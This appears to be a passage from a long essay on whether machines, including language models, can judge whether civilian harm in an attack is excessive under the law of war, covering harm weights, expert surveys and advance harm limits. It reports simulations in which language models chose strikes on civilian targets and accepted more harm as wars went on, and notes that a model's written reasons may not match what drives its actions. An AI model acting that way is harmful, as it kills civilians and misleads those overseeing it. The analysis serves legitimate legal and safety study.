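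It also assumes that an airman's life and a villager's count equally. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, supports a ratio of roughly one to one between a nation's own soldiers and enemy civilians. He thinks that an attack that kills 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is not necessarily disproportionate, but that killing "significantly more" civilians than the number of soldiers saved is morally impermissible. It is unclear whether 4 is significantly more than 3, so people who accept Hurka's ratio could still disagree about the village.

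Winter's test also differs slightly from the legal one. The treaty forbids "excessive" harm, and a strike could kill slightly more people than it saves without being excessive. Treating any excess of harm over gain as unlawful means setting *p* to 1. A state may adopt that threshold as policy, but the treaty's wording does not require it.

Deciding what to count is just as contentious. Winter would include all gains and all harms by default. He would assess military advantage across the whole operation, but only if the designers also count long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. He reports that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission considered an attack on a power station proportionate partly because the attack was meant to press Eritrea into a ceasefire. A machine that counts such political pressure will permit strikes that it would forbid if it counted only military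 effects.

He says policy makers, lawyers, ethicists and officers would set the numbers before deployment, away from the danger and confusion of battle. Governments already put figures on life for other purposes. In 2016, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.6 million. States could publish their weights, or agree with one another to count civilian harm more heavily. This is an advantage over leaving the numbers inside a program, but an enemy could use published weights to work out how many civilians must be near a launcher for an attack on it to be judged excessive.

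The closest civilian precedent comes from a German commission on automated driving, and it is less encouraging. The commission allowed manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of people injured, but not to give weight to age or sex. It concluded that nobody could set general rules in advance for choosing between one life and another, and it wanted the car to hand control back to the driver in those cases. Winter points out that a weapon cannot hand control back to its operator when its communications link is jammed.

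### Language models that reason in words

A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to generate more, could make the assessment without a table or a formula. It would receive a written description of the case: the launcher, the road it covers, the plan for the offensive, the ten villagers and the estimate of 4 deaths. Its instructions would include the proportionality rule and the commander's guidance. The model would write out the considerations for and against the attack and then give a verdict, which ordinary software would convert into permission or refusal.

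Such a system could take account of facts that fit no predefined input field, such as a report that the launcher's crew had fled. It would also partly answer Dorsey's objection, made in a 2025 policy note for the Hague think tank HCSS, that relying on quantification undermines language-based reasoning in military decisions.

The launcher's weight would not be a number written into the program, such as 3 or 5. It would come partly from the text the model learned from, partly from the developer's further training, in which people rate answers or write principles for the model to follow, and partly from the instructions for the mission. A tester could estimate the weight by repeating the case with 1, 2, 3 and more expected deaths and noting where the verdict changes. Suppose the verdict changes between 4 and 5 deaths when the description says "air-defence launcher", but between 2 and 3 when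 it says "missile lorry". If 3 or 4 deaths were expected, the person who wrote the description would then unintentionally decide the verdict by choosing one term over the other.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If 60 runs out of 100 allow the village strike, someone has to decide whether a majority is enough or whether the machine should require 95. Choosing that cut-off is another way of setting a weight. The written reasons are only a partial safeguard, since they can be sensible without reflecting what determined the model's answer.

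*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) assesses the legal and moral risks when language models choose military targets. It tests existing models and does not propose a weapon. Even to mark the models' answers, the researchers needed thresholds set by people for how much civilian harm was acceptable, which they borrowed from the American military concept of a non-combatant casualty value.

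### When the judgement moves to the designer

According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), militaries are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians. *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* uses interviews with military practitioners to examine attempts to encode the legal concept of reasonableness. It warns that fixing problems in such systems one at a time can make the remaining uncertainties seem normal.

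Some lawyers expect encoding to improve the law. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026) argues that AI is likely to make some indeterminate elements of targeting law more objective. A machine that always values a launcher at 5 is more consistent than a series of tired officers. But if one army uses 5 and another uses 3, their machines will disagree about the village even though each is consistent. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computation will displace the judgement of context on which a lawful decision depends.

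The designer may not belong to the armed forces. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) examines industry's role in making military AI "lawful by design", which involves relying on a supplier to deliver systems that comply with the law. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) traces a dispute that began in February 2026 over a contract between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic. It treats the central issue as who determines the legal, ethical and safety limits of AI used in war. If a military buys a language model to judge excessiveness, the supplier's training choices, whether or not they were made with weapons in mind, help determine how much value the model assigns to a target such as a launcher.

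This is a legal problem as well as a political one, because the proportionality duty falls on the commander who activates the weapon and probably not on the engineer who chose the weight. To make the judgement their own, commanders would have to know the weight and agree with it for that operation. They could read Arkin's table or a published list of values in a few minutes. For a neural network or a language model, they would need results from trial cases close to the limit, with the same type of target and form of description as in the field. A commander who would accept at most 3 deaths for the launcher should not activate a weapon whose trials imply a limit of 5.

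## Whether judging excessiveness requires general intelligence

Testing can show how much civilian harm a machine accepts for a given target. But some philosophers and lawyers think no test result could make the machine acceptable, because deciding what is excessive takes general intelligence, meaning competence across the full range of human cognitive tasks. If they are right, a weapons reviewer can reject machine reasoning without examining any particular design.

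Their argument has four premises:

1. Civilian harm and military advantage share no scale.
2. Weighing them without a scale takes an understanding of the social, moral and military setting.
3. Only general understanding at the human level supplies this.
4. No machine has such understanding.

Zając argued along these lines in 2023 and cited two legal scholars in support. Maziar Homayounnejad considers the judgement highly abstract and says it calls for "metacognitive thinking", or thinking about one's own thinking. Zając cites Kowalczewska for the view that AI below human intelligence could not meet the standard, and adds that this holds however permissive the standard is. He concedes that people judge proportionality imprecisely and explain their judgements badly, but he thinks a machine is still not the kind of agent that can reason in the required way. He therefore prefers that people make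 the judgement in advance.

### Comparing things that share no scale

Zając gives examples of how hard it is to measure different values against each other. Saving the cathedral of Notre-Dame from complete destruction may be worth one life or ten, depending on whom you ask, while a thousand seems clearly too many. But someone who insisted that making seven families homeless to save one life is acceptable, and that making eight homeless is not, would sound insane. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* describes the core of the principle as "a directive to weigh incommensurables", but rejects the common view that this prevents the rule from being a real constraint.

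Harm and advantage indeed have no common unit, but that is as true for a colonel as for a machine. The law still requires attackers to compare them. People often compare things without a common unit, as when a town council chooses between a new school and a flood wall. Chatham House (2018) calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate standard" and says that attackers must assign a value or weight to the harm and balance it against the advantage.

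Because there is no such scale, somebody had to choose the software's weights, so a supplier cannot justifiably claim that the software has calculated the correct answer. The machine's answer could still be reasonable.

### What understanding the judgement takes

Even knowing for certain how many people an attack will kill may not be enough to judge whether it is acceptable. Zając asks whether soldiers may kill three enemy soldiers if two civilians will also die. He thinks it depends partly on the usual ratio in that kind of fighting. Killing two civilians along with three soldiers might be acceptable in fierce urban combat and much less so elsewhere, though it would be unlikely to break the law in either case.

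He also discusses a real case from the legal scholar Gary Solis. An American captain, under fire and with two men wounded, fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and child, after trying other ways to drive the occupants out. By Hurka's one-to-one ratio, the strike was acceptable if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but it would not have been if the building had contained two mothers with two children each. A very simple program could compare two lives with two or six, but the captain needed much more understanding to work out whether his men would die and whether he could save them another way.

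A stricter rule might reduce how much a machine needs to understand. The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that attackers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. A machine following his rule would only have to recognise clearly proportionate attacks, and could hold fire in all other cases.

A case can look clear because the machine has failed to detect what is unusual about it. A strike on the launcher in open country would cause 0.1 expected deaths. Suppose its crew agreed overnight to defect and are now driving it towards the attacker's lines. Destroying it would bring no military advantage, so even a small risk to a civilian would be excessive. A machine with no information about the defection, or no grasp of what defecting means, would have no reason to treat the case as doubtful.

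This is the best support for the premise about understanding, because it applies to easy cases as well as hard ones. But a human pilot who had not heard about the defection would make the same mistake. The machine does worse than the pilot only if it receives the news and fails to recognize its relevance.

The premise that only human-level intelligence can supply the understanding is weaker. Zając distinguishes between performing moral reasoning and merely imitating it, which is what he thinks a machine trained on human examples would do. He may be right, but the reasonable commander standard concerns the conclusion that someone reaches. An imitation that reached acceptable conclusions for every mission would satisfy that part of the test, whatever was going on inside it. (Whether the law also requires a person to reach the conclusion is a separate question.)

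Zając therefore needs to show that imitation would fail somewhere. He doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply a good enough set of solved cases, and thinks that a machine could not learn the relevant strategic and political factors from a limited number of examples. That prediction was reasonable for a program trained only on past strikes, but it is less secure for a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text about war, politics and ordinary life before it is given any targeting cases.

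### A proof from the halting problem

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use mathematics to argue that no computer can always act morally, even when it has all the facts and one choice is clearly right.

Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. No program can solve this for every case. If somebody wrote a perfect checker, a programmer could write a second program that takes any program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own code. The second program would then run forever if the prediction was "it stops", and stop if the prediction was "it runs forever". When run on its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction,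 so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral dilemma about a railway. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for controlling the points, along with its full source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, and release her if it could not. The dangerous instruction might run only after a rare input, so the robot has to decide whether any input would ever trigger it.

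They then show that a robot that always decided correctly could also solve the halting problem. For any program, the engineer could write software that, on an input of length *n*, simulates the program's first *n* steps and reaches the dangerous instruction only if the program has stopped by then. Some input therefore triggers the danger if and only if the program eventually stops. The engineer's software finishes quickly on every input, so a guarantee that it never gets stuck does not help the robot. In the military version, drones inspect the software of self-driving convoys and may attack a convoy only if its code is malicious.

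Englert and colleagues do not say whether this limit also applies to people, although they say that neither humans nor robots can solve their three simpler dilemmas, in which information is missing or every option is bad. The limit certainly applies to anyone who checks the code by following a written method, because that person is carrying out an algorithm. People could escape it only if human minds can do something that no computer can, and commanders who judge strikes have never had to demonstrate that ability.

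The theorem also does not support the claim that judging excessiveness requires general intelligence. A computer with general intelligence would face the same limit as any other computer, so if that limit disqualified a machine from judging proportionality, making the machine more intelligent would not help.

The proof also differs from the decision about the village. A strike involves a finite set of facts and a few numbers, and nobody has to predict what an arbitrary program will do on infinitely many inputs. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that their undecidable cases may be rare or artificial. A program can also be right every time it answers, provided that it sometimes gives no answer. The railway robot cannot withhold an answer, because detaining an innocent engineer indefinitely is also wrong. But a weapon can hold fire when its time runs out, because the proportionality rule never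 obliges anyone to attack.

The result does matter for weapons reviews, because it means no tool can verify every program that a supplier might submit. Englert and colleagues recommend that producers supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. Producers can do this by writing software that is simple enough to prove things about. Such a proof could establish that a weapon never fires when it estimates more than 3 deaths, but not that 3 is the right limit.

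### How far human experts agree

Requiring a machine to always judge correctly would also exceed the legal standard, which is that of a reasonable commander, not a perfect one. Solis holds that close cases are not violations, and Homayounnejad says that an attacker breaks the rule only if the expected harm significantly and unreasonably outweighs the advantage. A machine would not have to find the best answer, as long as it stayed within the range a reasonable commander might accept, and the width of that range can be measured.

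*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,483 people. Of these, 289 were academics from 11 countries who had published on the ethics or law of war, 234 were American or Israeli officers, and 960 were members of the American public. About 70 per cent of the academics considered themselves qualified to serve on an official inquiry.

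The participants read about a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. In one scenario, it could strike the enemy's general headquarters, which would considerably damage the enemy's ability to run the war. In the other, it could strike a relatively small air base, one of three the enemy was using. Both targets were beside densely populated areas, and the chance to attack would probably be gone the next day. The researchers specified that no attack causing less harm would achieve the same result, and told participants to ignore injuries and damage to property.

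Participants who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, for almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of deaths that they named. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The table shows the numbers participants named, with the range of the middle half of each group's answers in brackets.

| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Air base: median limit |
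|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 deaths (50 to 500) | 50 deaths (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 deaths (30 to 200) | 50 deaths (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 deaths (10 to 100) | 40 deaths (12 to 100) |

If you picked two of these officers at random, there would be a one in eight chance (2 × ¼ × ¼) that one had set a limit in the lowest quarter and the other in the highest. Their limits for the headquarters would then differ by a factor of at least 200 ÷ 30, or nearly seven. The same comparison between academics gives a factor of at least ten. Neither the officers' combat experience nor the academics' field made a substantial difference to their answers.

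American experts gave higher limits than the others and disagreed more among themselves. To measure disagreement, Statman and colleagues divided the width of the middle range by the median, and treated a result above 1 as too much disagreement. The results ranged from 1.15, for non-American academics judging the headquarters, to 5.43, for American officers judging the same target. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the missing quantity is a coefficient that would convert military value into permitted deaths, and that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

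In the experiment, only 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public named a number for the headquarters, so the medians describe a minority of each group. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responded to the study, attributes part of the disagreement to different estimates of the military advantage. Such differences were possible because the scenarios described each target's value only in general terms. Two officers who agreed on how to weigh a death could still have set different limits because they disagreed about how much the headquarters mattered.

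*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the version of the study in the *European Journal of International Law*, concludes that the results cast doubt on how reliably the proportionality rule protects civilians. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the philosophical implications, questions whether experts who disagree so widely can give practical guidance. An engineer who wanted these experts to set a machine's limit would have the same difficulty.

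The spread in the experts' answers makes it easier for a machine to give an answer that some experts would accept. A program that replied "50 deaths" to every question would fall within the middle range for all three groups and both targets, though on the lower boundary for the academics in the case of the headquarters. But the program would understand nothing and would also accept 50 deaths for a lorry, so an answer within the human range is poor evidence of judgement.

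This program is not sensitive to the value of the target. The academics and officers were. When the researchers compared each person's two answers, both groups on average accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, even though the officers' medians were equal. The public showed no reliable difference. Members of the public have general intelligence, so it is evidently not enough, and some of what the judgement needs must come from training or specialised knowledge. This weakens the idea that general intelligence matters most, though it does not prove that a machine could manage without it.

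The order in which the two scenarios appeared also affected the academics' answers, though the researchers found no such effect among the officers. Ordinary software that received the same facts in a fixed format would not have this bias.

Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who responded to the study, thinks people who look for an exact number misunderstand the rule. In his view, it protects civilians mainly through the process it imposes on commanders, who must gather intelligence, plan carefully, warn civilians where they can and investigate afterwards. He notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. On this reading, a machine that named a sensible limit without trying to find out who was in the houses would have failed, even though the experiment would have given it full marks.

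### Language models in simulated wars

Language models have the broad competence that earlier targeting software lacked, so they are the natural candidates for testing the argument. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in simulated wars in 2025.

In each simulation, one model controlled all six invented countries in an air war. In each of 14 turns, a country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, including diplomatic messages, cyber operations and de-escalation. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten in each of three regions.

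| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation allowed at most 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. Any deliberate attack on civilians is still unlawful. But these choices broke the ban on aiming at civilians, which involves no weighing, and a weapon could prevent them with a list of forbidden targets.

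The dual-use strikes are more relevant to proportionality. Drinkall assigned each type of dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a residential city as 221. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. It rose for all three models, which suggests that a model's answer to a single question may be a poor guide to how it will act later in a war.

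These averages still do not show that any strike was excessive. They include attacks on civilian targets, which are unlawful however few people they kill, and they leave out military advantage. A railway station counts as 30 deaths whether it is empty or crowded, and whether or not it supplies an army. A commander might also have good reason to accept more harm later in a war if the targets had become more important.

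Drinkall acknowledges that such a war rarely has a single right answer, that the study has no human comparison, and that a menu on which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. Officers playing the same game might have done better or worse. The three models are also far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, although anyone could repeat the simulations with a newer model.

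Drinkall also describes tests that are less relevant to the question. In 2025, Mavi and colleagues gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and measured how often the models refused. That year, the company Scale AI used 400 expert-written scenarios to test how readily models escalate diplomatic crises, among other tendencies. A model that refuses to bomb a hospital has recognised a prohibition, but its refusal doesn't show how many deaths it would accept in an attack on the launcher beside the village.

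### Checkable tasks and judgements without an answer key

The premise that no machine has general understanding has become harder to defend since 2023. Language models can now write and test long programs, prove mathematical theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision.

The premise is hard to apply to such models because it assumes that a machine either has general understanding or lacks it. A model may be better than most officers at one part of a commander's work and worse at another. A commander has to notice which of fifty facts in a report changes the case, and recognise when someone else's judgement is better. Skill at programming is weak evidence of either ability.

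Even perfect scores in programming and mathematics would not show that a model can judge excessiveness. Developers can check a program by running it and a mathematical proof with proof-checking software, so they can count a model's successes and reward them in training. Nobody can check in this way whether four deaths were too many for destroying the launcher. If the attack kills four people, that is evidence about the harm estimate, but it does not show whether the military advantage was worth four lives.

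Tasks that are merely hard to score, such as writing an essay, are a closer comparison, but even there graders can agree on a standard before marking. The academics in the experiment by Statman and colleagues would not make a panel with an agreed standard, because their limits for the headquarters differed so much. Success on long technical tasks is good evidence that a model can follow a complicated plan and keep track of facts, but it does not show how much weight the model gives to a villager's life.

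A model's answer to one question may also differ from its behaviour over a long task. Drinkall cites *MT-Eval*, a 2024 study by Kwan and colleagues, which found that models that do well on single questions often have difficulty staying consistent over longer exchanges. A model might therefore produce a sound opinion against the village strike in an examination and still order the strike when it controlled the weapon.

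Anthropic has sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the main reason was that current models were not reliable enough, so using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of trained troops, but accepted that they might one day be important for national defence. His objection is to present systems and leaves open whether a future machine could be good enough. Few organisations know the models better than Anthropic, but its statement is an opinion and not a test result.

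### What a passing test would have to show

A test of a machine that judges excessiveness should begin with cases on which nearly all commanders agree, because the machine's answers to these can be marked right or wrong. For example, it would have to refuse every attack expected to kill a hundred civilians to destroy one ordinary tank. If its true error rate on such cases were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at about 3,000 cases. A supplier would therefore need roughly 3,000 varied cases without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

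For cases in the disputed middle, the testers would need a human comparison. They could give the same files to the machine and to a panel of experienced commanders, stating each target's military value so that disagreements about value are not mistaken for disagreements about excessiveness. The machine's limits should fall within the panel's range, rise when the target becomes more important, and stay the same when someone only reorders the report or calls the launcher a "missile lorry". The program that always answers "50 deaths" would fall within the panel's range for some targets but fail once the testers changed the target's value.

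Some cases should look ordinary except for one fact that reverses the answer, such as the crew's decision to defect. People outside the company should write these cases after the model's training ends, so that it cannot have learned them. Other cases should leave out important information, such as a recent count of the people in the houses. A reasonable commander would look for that information if time allowed, and the machine should either do the same or hold fire.

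The machine would also have to pass while controlling a simulated weapon through a long campaign, because what it writes may not match what it does, and it may accept more harm as the war goes on. Testers should record what it strikes as well as what it writes. They would have to repeat the whole test after any update to the model, because a new version may assess harm to the same village differently.

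## Approving limits on civilian harm in advance

A commander who does not trust a machine to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive can make that judgement before launch and give the weapon the result as an instruction. The instruction may be one number for one launcher or a long document covering a whole mission. When it covers more situations, its author can know less about each one.

### One named target

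The narrowest instruction is a harm limit for a target that somebody has already found. Suppose a drone has filmed a launcher parked under a bridge. The commander studies the footage, decides what destroying that launcher is worth and sets the limit accordingly. The weapon only has to find the launcher, estimate the harm and compare the estimate with the limit. If it cannot keep the harm within the limit, it calls off the strike.

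Zając points out that pilots already work in this way. Generals decide how much harm an important target can justify, because they know the wider plan, and the pilot carries out the strike on their conditions. He sees no moral difference if a machine replaces the pilot, and he thinks colonels or majors could set the limits for less important targets. The comparison is fair for judging whether harm is excessive, but a pilot can hold fire if the launcher's crew are waving a white flag, while a machine would need a separate instruction to do so.

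This form suits targets that commanders know about beforehand, such as headquarters and bridges, but not launchers that nobody has found yet. Because a person has picked the target, under most definitions the weapon would not count as autonomous for that strike.

### A class of targets

Zając's "price tag" is meant for launchers that nobody has found. The commander and staff set one limit on civilian harm for a typical launcher in the sector and revise it every few days. The weapon has to recognise launchers as well as estimate the civilian harm from attacking them, and no person assesses the particular launcher it attacks.

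Zając restricts the proposal to hardware such as tanks, artillery and air-defence launchers, which he thinks have some minimum military value almost wherever they are. The limit can vary within a class of hardware. Maziar Homayounnejad, whom Zając quotes, suggests programming changes to it in advance, depending on how many other targets the attackers have destroyed or whether tanks appear singly or in groups. If an air route becomes safe once eight launchers are destroyed, the limit could be 3 expected civilian deaths for each of the first eight and zero after that. This only works if the weapon has an up-to-date count of destroyed launchers, so it is a poor choice where the enemy is jamming communications.

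The limit can also distinguish between kinds of harm. A limit on deaths alone would allow the weapon to destroy an empty village. A commander might instead allow one expected death, three serious injuries and two wrecked houses, and forbid any damage to a water-pumping station.

The most cautious version sets the limit at practically zero. Zając would ignore damage as minor as a felled tree in a dense forest or a pothole in a country road, but would otherwise have the weapon hold fire whenever it predicted civilian harm.

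### One expected death or five

Suppose the commander sets a limit of 1 expected death for any launcher in the sector, and the weapon finds the two launchers from the earlier example:

- open country: 0.1 is below 1, so the weapon strikes
- beside the village: 4 is above 1, so the weapon holds fire

With a limit of 5, the weapon strikes both.

A commander could defend the limit of 1 in several ways. The enemy may have so many launchers that losing one makes little difference, or the attacker's aircraft may have another route. The commander may also distrust the estimates. If refugees could have tripled the number of people in each house since the last count, an estimate of 1 might mean 3 deaths, so a commander prepared to accept 3 deaths should set the limit at 1.

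A limit of 5 civilian deaths needs a stronger reason. Suppose three helicopters, each carrying 20 wounded soldiers, have to fly through the sector that night, and a launcher near their route has a 10 per cent chance of shooting down each one. Leaving the launcher in place would lead to 3 × 20 × 0.1 = 6 expected deaths among the wounded. A commander who gives a soldier's life and a civilian's equal weight could then accept 5 civilian deaths to destroy it. But this reason applies only to launchers within range of the route, and only until the last helicopter lands, so the higher limit should be restricted in the same way.

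Staff might also arrive at 5 by mistakenly asking how high the limit must be for the weapon to hit most of the launchers it finds. This would fit the permitted harm to the available targets without considering what destroying them is worth.

A limit on expected deaths can also hide how bad the worst outcome would be. For the strike beside the village, the chance that more than five people die is about 17 per cent if their fates are independent, but 40 per cent if they are all sheltering in one building. The commander could separate these cases by adding a second condition, such as a maximum 20 per cent chance of more than five deaths. With this condition and a limit of 5 expected deaths, the weapon would strike if the villagers' fates were independent but hold fire if they were all in one building. However, this would require information about where the villagers were, which a camera above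 the village may not provide.

Neither limit removes the duty to take precautions, so the weapon must still wait if the launcher is about to leave the village and waiting is feasible.

### A graded table

A military could use one table for all classes instead of choosing a separate number for each. Wright, in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*, grades both the military advantage and the expected harm as marginal, moderate or substantial. The table gives a verdict for each pair of grades.

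| Military advantage | Marginal harm | Moderate harm | Substantial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate* | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate* | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate?* |

The asterisks mark cases where Wright would have commanders refrain from attacking during a counterinsurgency, because civilian deaths can strengthen the rebels. The question mark reflects a dispute among lawyers. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol holds that incidental losses should never be extensive, while other experts accept that a valuable enough target can justify extensive losses.

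Wright wrote for human commanders and their legal advisers, but a weapon could also use the table if the commander graded the advantage of each class of target and someone put figures on the grades of harm. In a footnote, Wright gives sample figures of 0 to 1 civilian casualties for marginal harm, 2 to 4 for moderate harm and 5 or more for substantial harm. With these figures, the table limits civilian casualties to 1 for a target of marginal value and 4 for one of moderate value. If the commander grades the launcher as marginal, a strike beside the village is excessive. If the commander grades it as moderate, the strike is just within the limit, except in a counterinsurgency, where the limit falls to 1.

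Software would apply these figures more literally than a lawyer would. The figures leave gaps between whole numbers, so someone has to decide whether an estimate of 4.2 counts as 4, or as 5 if the machine rounds up as American analysts do. Because the "marginal" range includes zero casualties, a literal reading would bar a strike on a marginal target in a counterinsurgency even with no civilians nearby.

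Wright's worked example is a bridge in a city, held by 35 enemy soldiers with four light armoured vehicles and a tank. A three-storey block of flats beside it has 36 to 72 civilians inside. An air strike could damage 15 per cent of the building and kill or seriously wound between four and nine of them. On the sample figures, four casualties are moderate harm and nine are substantial. If the bridge has moderate value, the strike is proportionate with four casualties and excessive with five or more. If the residents were spread evenly through the building, 15 per cent of them would be about 5 to 11 people, and the whole range would count as substantial. Anyone adapting the table for a weapon would have to specify which end of such a range to use, and the top is the cautious choice.

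Zając objects that the table only moves the vagueness of "excessive" into the words "marginal", "moderate" and "substantial". This is true if the words are used without figures. Figures can make the grades of harm precise enough for a machine to apply, but military advantage has no comparable figures, so a person still has to grade the advantage of attacking the target.

### Written directives

The broadest form of advance approval is a set of written instructions for a whole mission. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls this an "advance control directive". She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide for themselves.

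Commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would prepare the directive together. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up long, uneventful patrols. The directive would cover the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function, and the records the system must keep. During the mission, the system would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the responses that people had authorised.

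Devitt offers a framework and leaves the detailed limits to each state. Her list of the directive's contents has no separate entry for a harm limit, although one would fit among the mission's parameters. A directive that allowed 1 expected death per launcher, listed the buildings to avoid and ordered the weapon to hold fire in every other case would leave the machine very little to judge. If the directive said only that the commander had a low tolerance for civilian casualties, the machine would have to turn that phrase into a number, and so decide much of what counts as excessive harm itself.

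Devitt expects what a weapon system may do to depend partly on its commander's attitude to risk. Two weapons of the same model could therefore act differently in the same village if different officers had signed their directives. Pilots under different commanders already differ in this way. But a weapons reviewer who has examined the model with one directive should not assume that the result holds for another.

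Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every combination of illness and treatment beforehand. She thinks weapons may be easier to plan for, since their designers can restrict them to a few functions and they cannot depart from what the commander authorised. But this rigidity is also a drawback, because a weapon that has lost its data link can only follow its instructions or stop, whereas a doctor can consult the family if a directive does not fit the patient's condition.

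Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander accepts risks on behalf of strangers. Devitt responds to a similar objection by saying that commanders do risk something, because they would have to answer for the consequences and might suffer lasting moral distress. That risk gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it does not make the two kinds of directive equivalent.

The precedent is more useful as a guide to how commanders should prepare. A care directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and spoke repeatedly with medical experts. Devitt argues by the same reasoning that commanders who saw only part of the relevant information cannot take full moral responsibility for what they approved. A legal adviser should therefore ask what the commander knew when signing, for example whether they knew how old the population figures were and how often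 the sensors miss people indoors.

### Objections to fixing a number

Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, argues that nobody can define proportionality in the abstract, because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. The facts on both sides of the balance keep changing and people weigh them differently, so he thinks there is no single set of assessments to program. He writes that machines are good at calculating quantities, but that this judgement is qualitative. He later makes the same point about the changing value of a radar, and Zając responds to that example by shortening the interval before the attack.

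Wagner objected to decisions fixed in software. Advance approval meets part of his objection, because a commander can set the limit hours before the strike with the current battle in mind. But a commander who sets one limit for a whole class of targets does not know the circumstances of each strike. The limit therefore has to be low enough for the least valuable launcher the weapon is likely to attack. If a limit of 5 is right only for launchers covering the main road, it is too high for the whole sector.

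Louise Doswald-Beck, another legal scholar, says more bluntly that it is "impossible to state that a factory is worth x civilians". Zając, who takes the remark from Daniele Amoroso, agrees if she means that nobody can give an exact figure, such as 241. He disagrees if she means that nobody can call one number of deaths clearly excessive for a target and a lower number clearly acceptable. If nobody could, commanders and courts could not apply the proportionality rule.

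His answer shows that some numbers are acceptable, but a weapon must be given a single number, and the argument gives no reason to choose 5 over 4 or 6. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary in the same way, since driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous, but it can still be a sensible way to keep drivers well below dangerous speeds. For the same reason, a commander should choose a number near the bottom of the acceptable range, where few reasonable people would call the harm excessive.

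Amoroso himself objects that price tags trivialise the assessment by making it merely quantitative. He wants attackers to consider which kinds of civilians and objects they might harm, as well as the delayed effects. According to Zając, he also regards the lives of some civilians, such as children, as more valuable than others. Zając rejects this ranking because he thinks it is more likely to make some groups seem like acceptable targets than to protect the rest. He also argues that staff have to value buildings and infrastructure beforehand anyway, since a tank commander may be unable to tell a water purification plant from any other building. Separate limits for different kinds of harm would meet much of Amoroso's objection, but they could not cover a kind of harm that nobody had anticipated.

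Zając concedes that a formula may be too crude for the most important strategic targets, and wants people to assess those one at a time. He argues that tanks and supply lorries are different because armies make tens of thousands of very similar decisions about attacking them in a war.

He also denies that following rules thoughtful people wrote in advance is inhuman. Hospitals follow such rules in triage, when they have more patients than they can treat. Few people, he says, would have wanted local doctors to decide by intuition who got a Covid vaccine first. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks life-and-death decisions must always be made on the spot. It gives weaker support to harm limits, because a triage rule distributes help among people who could all benefit, while a harm limit allows an attacker to kill people who gain nothing. The nurse applying a triage rule can also see the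 patient and question the result.

### American casualty cut-off values

Human crews have worked under numerical limits before. The American limit was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). If analysts expected a strike to kill more civilians than this number, the officer in charge had to ask a higher authority for approval.

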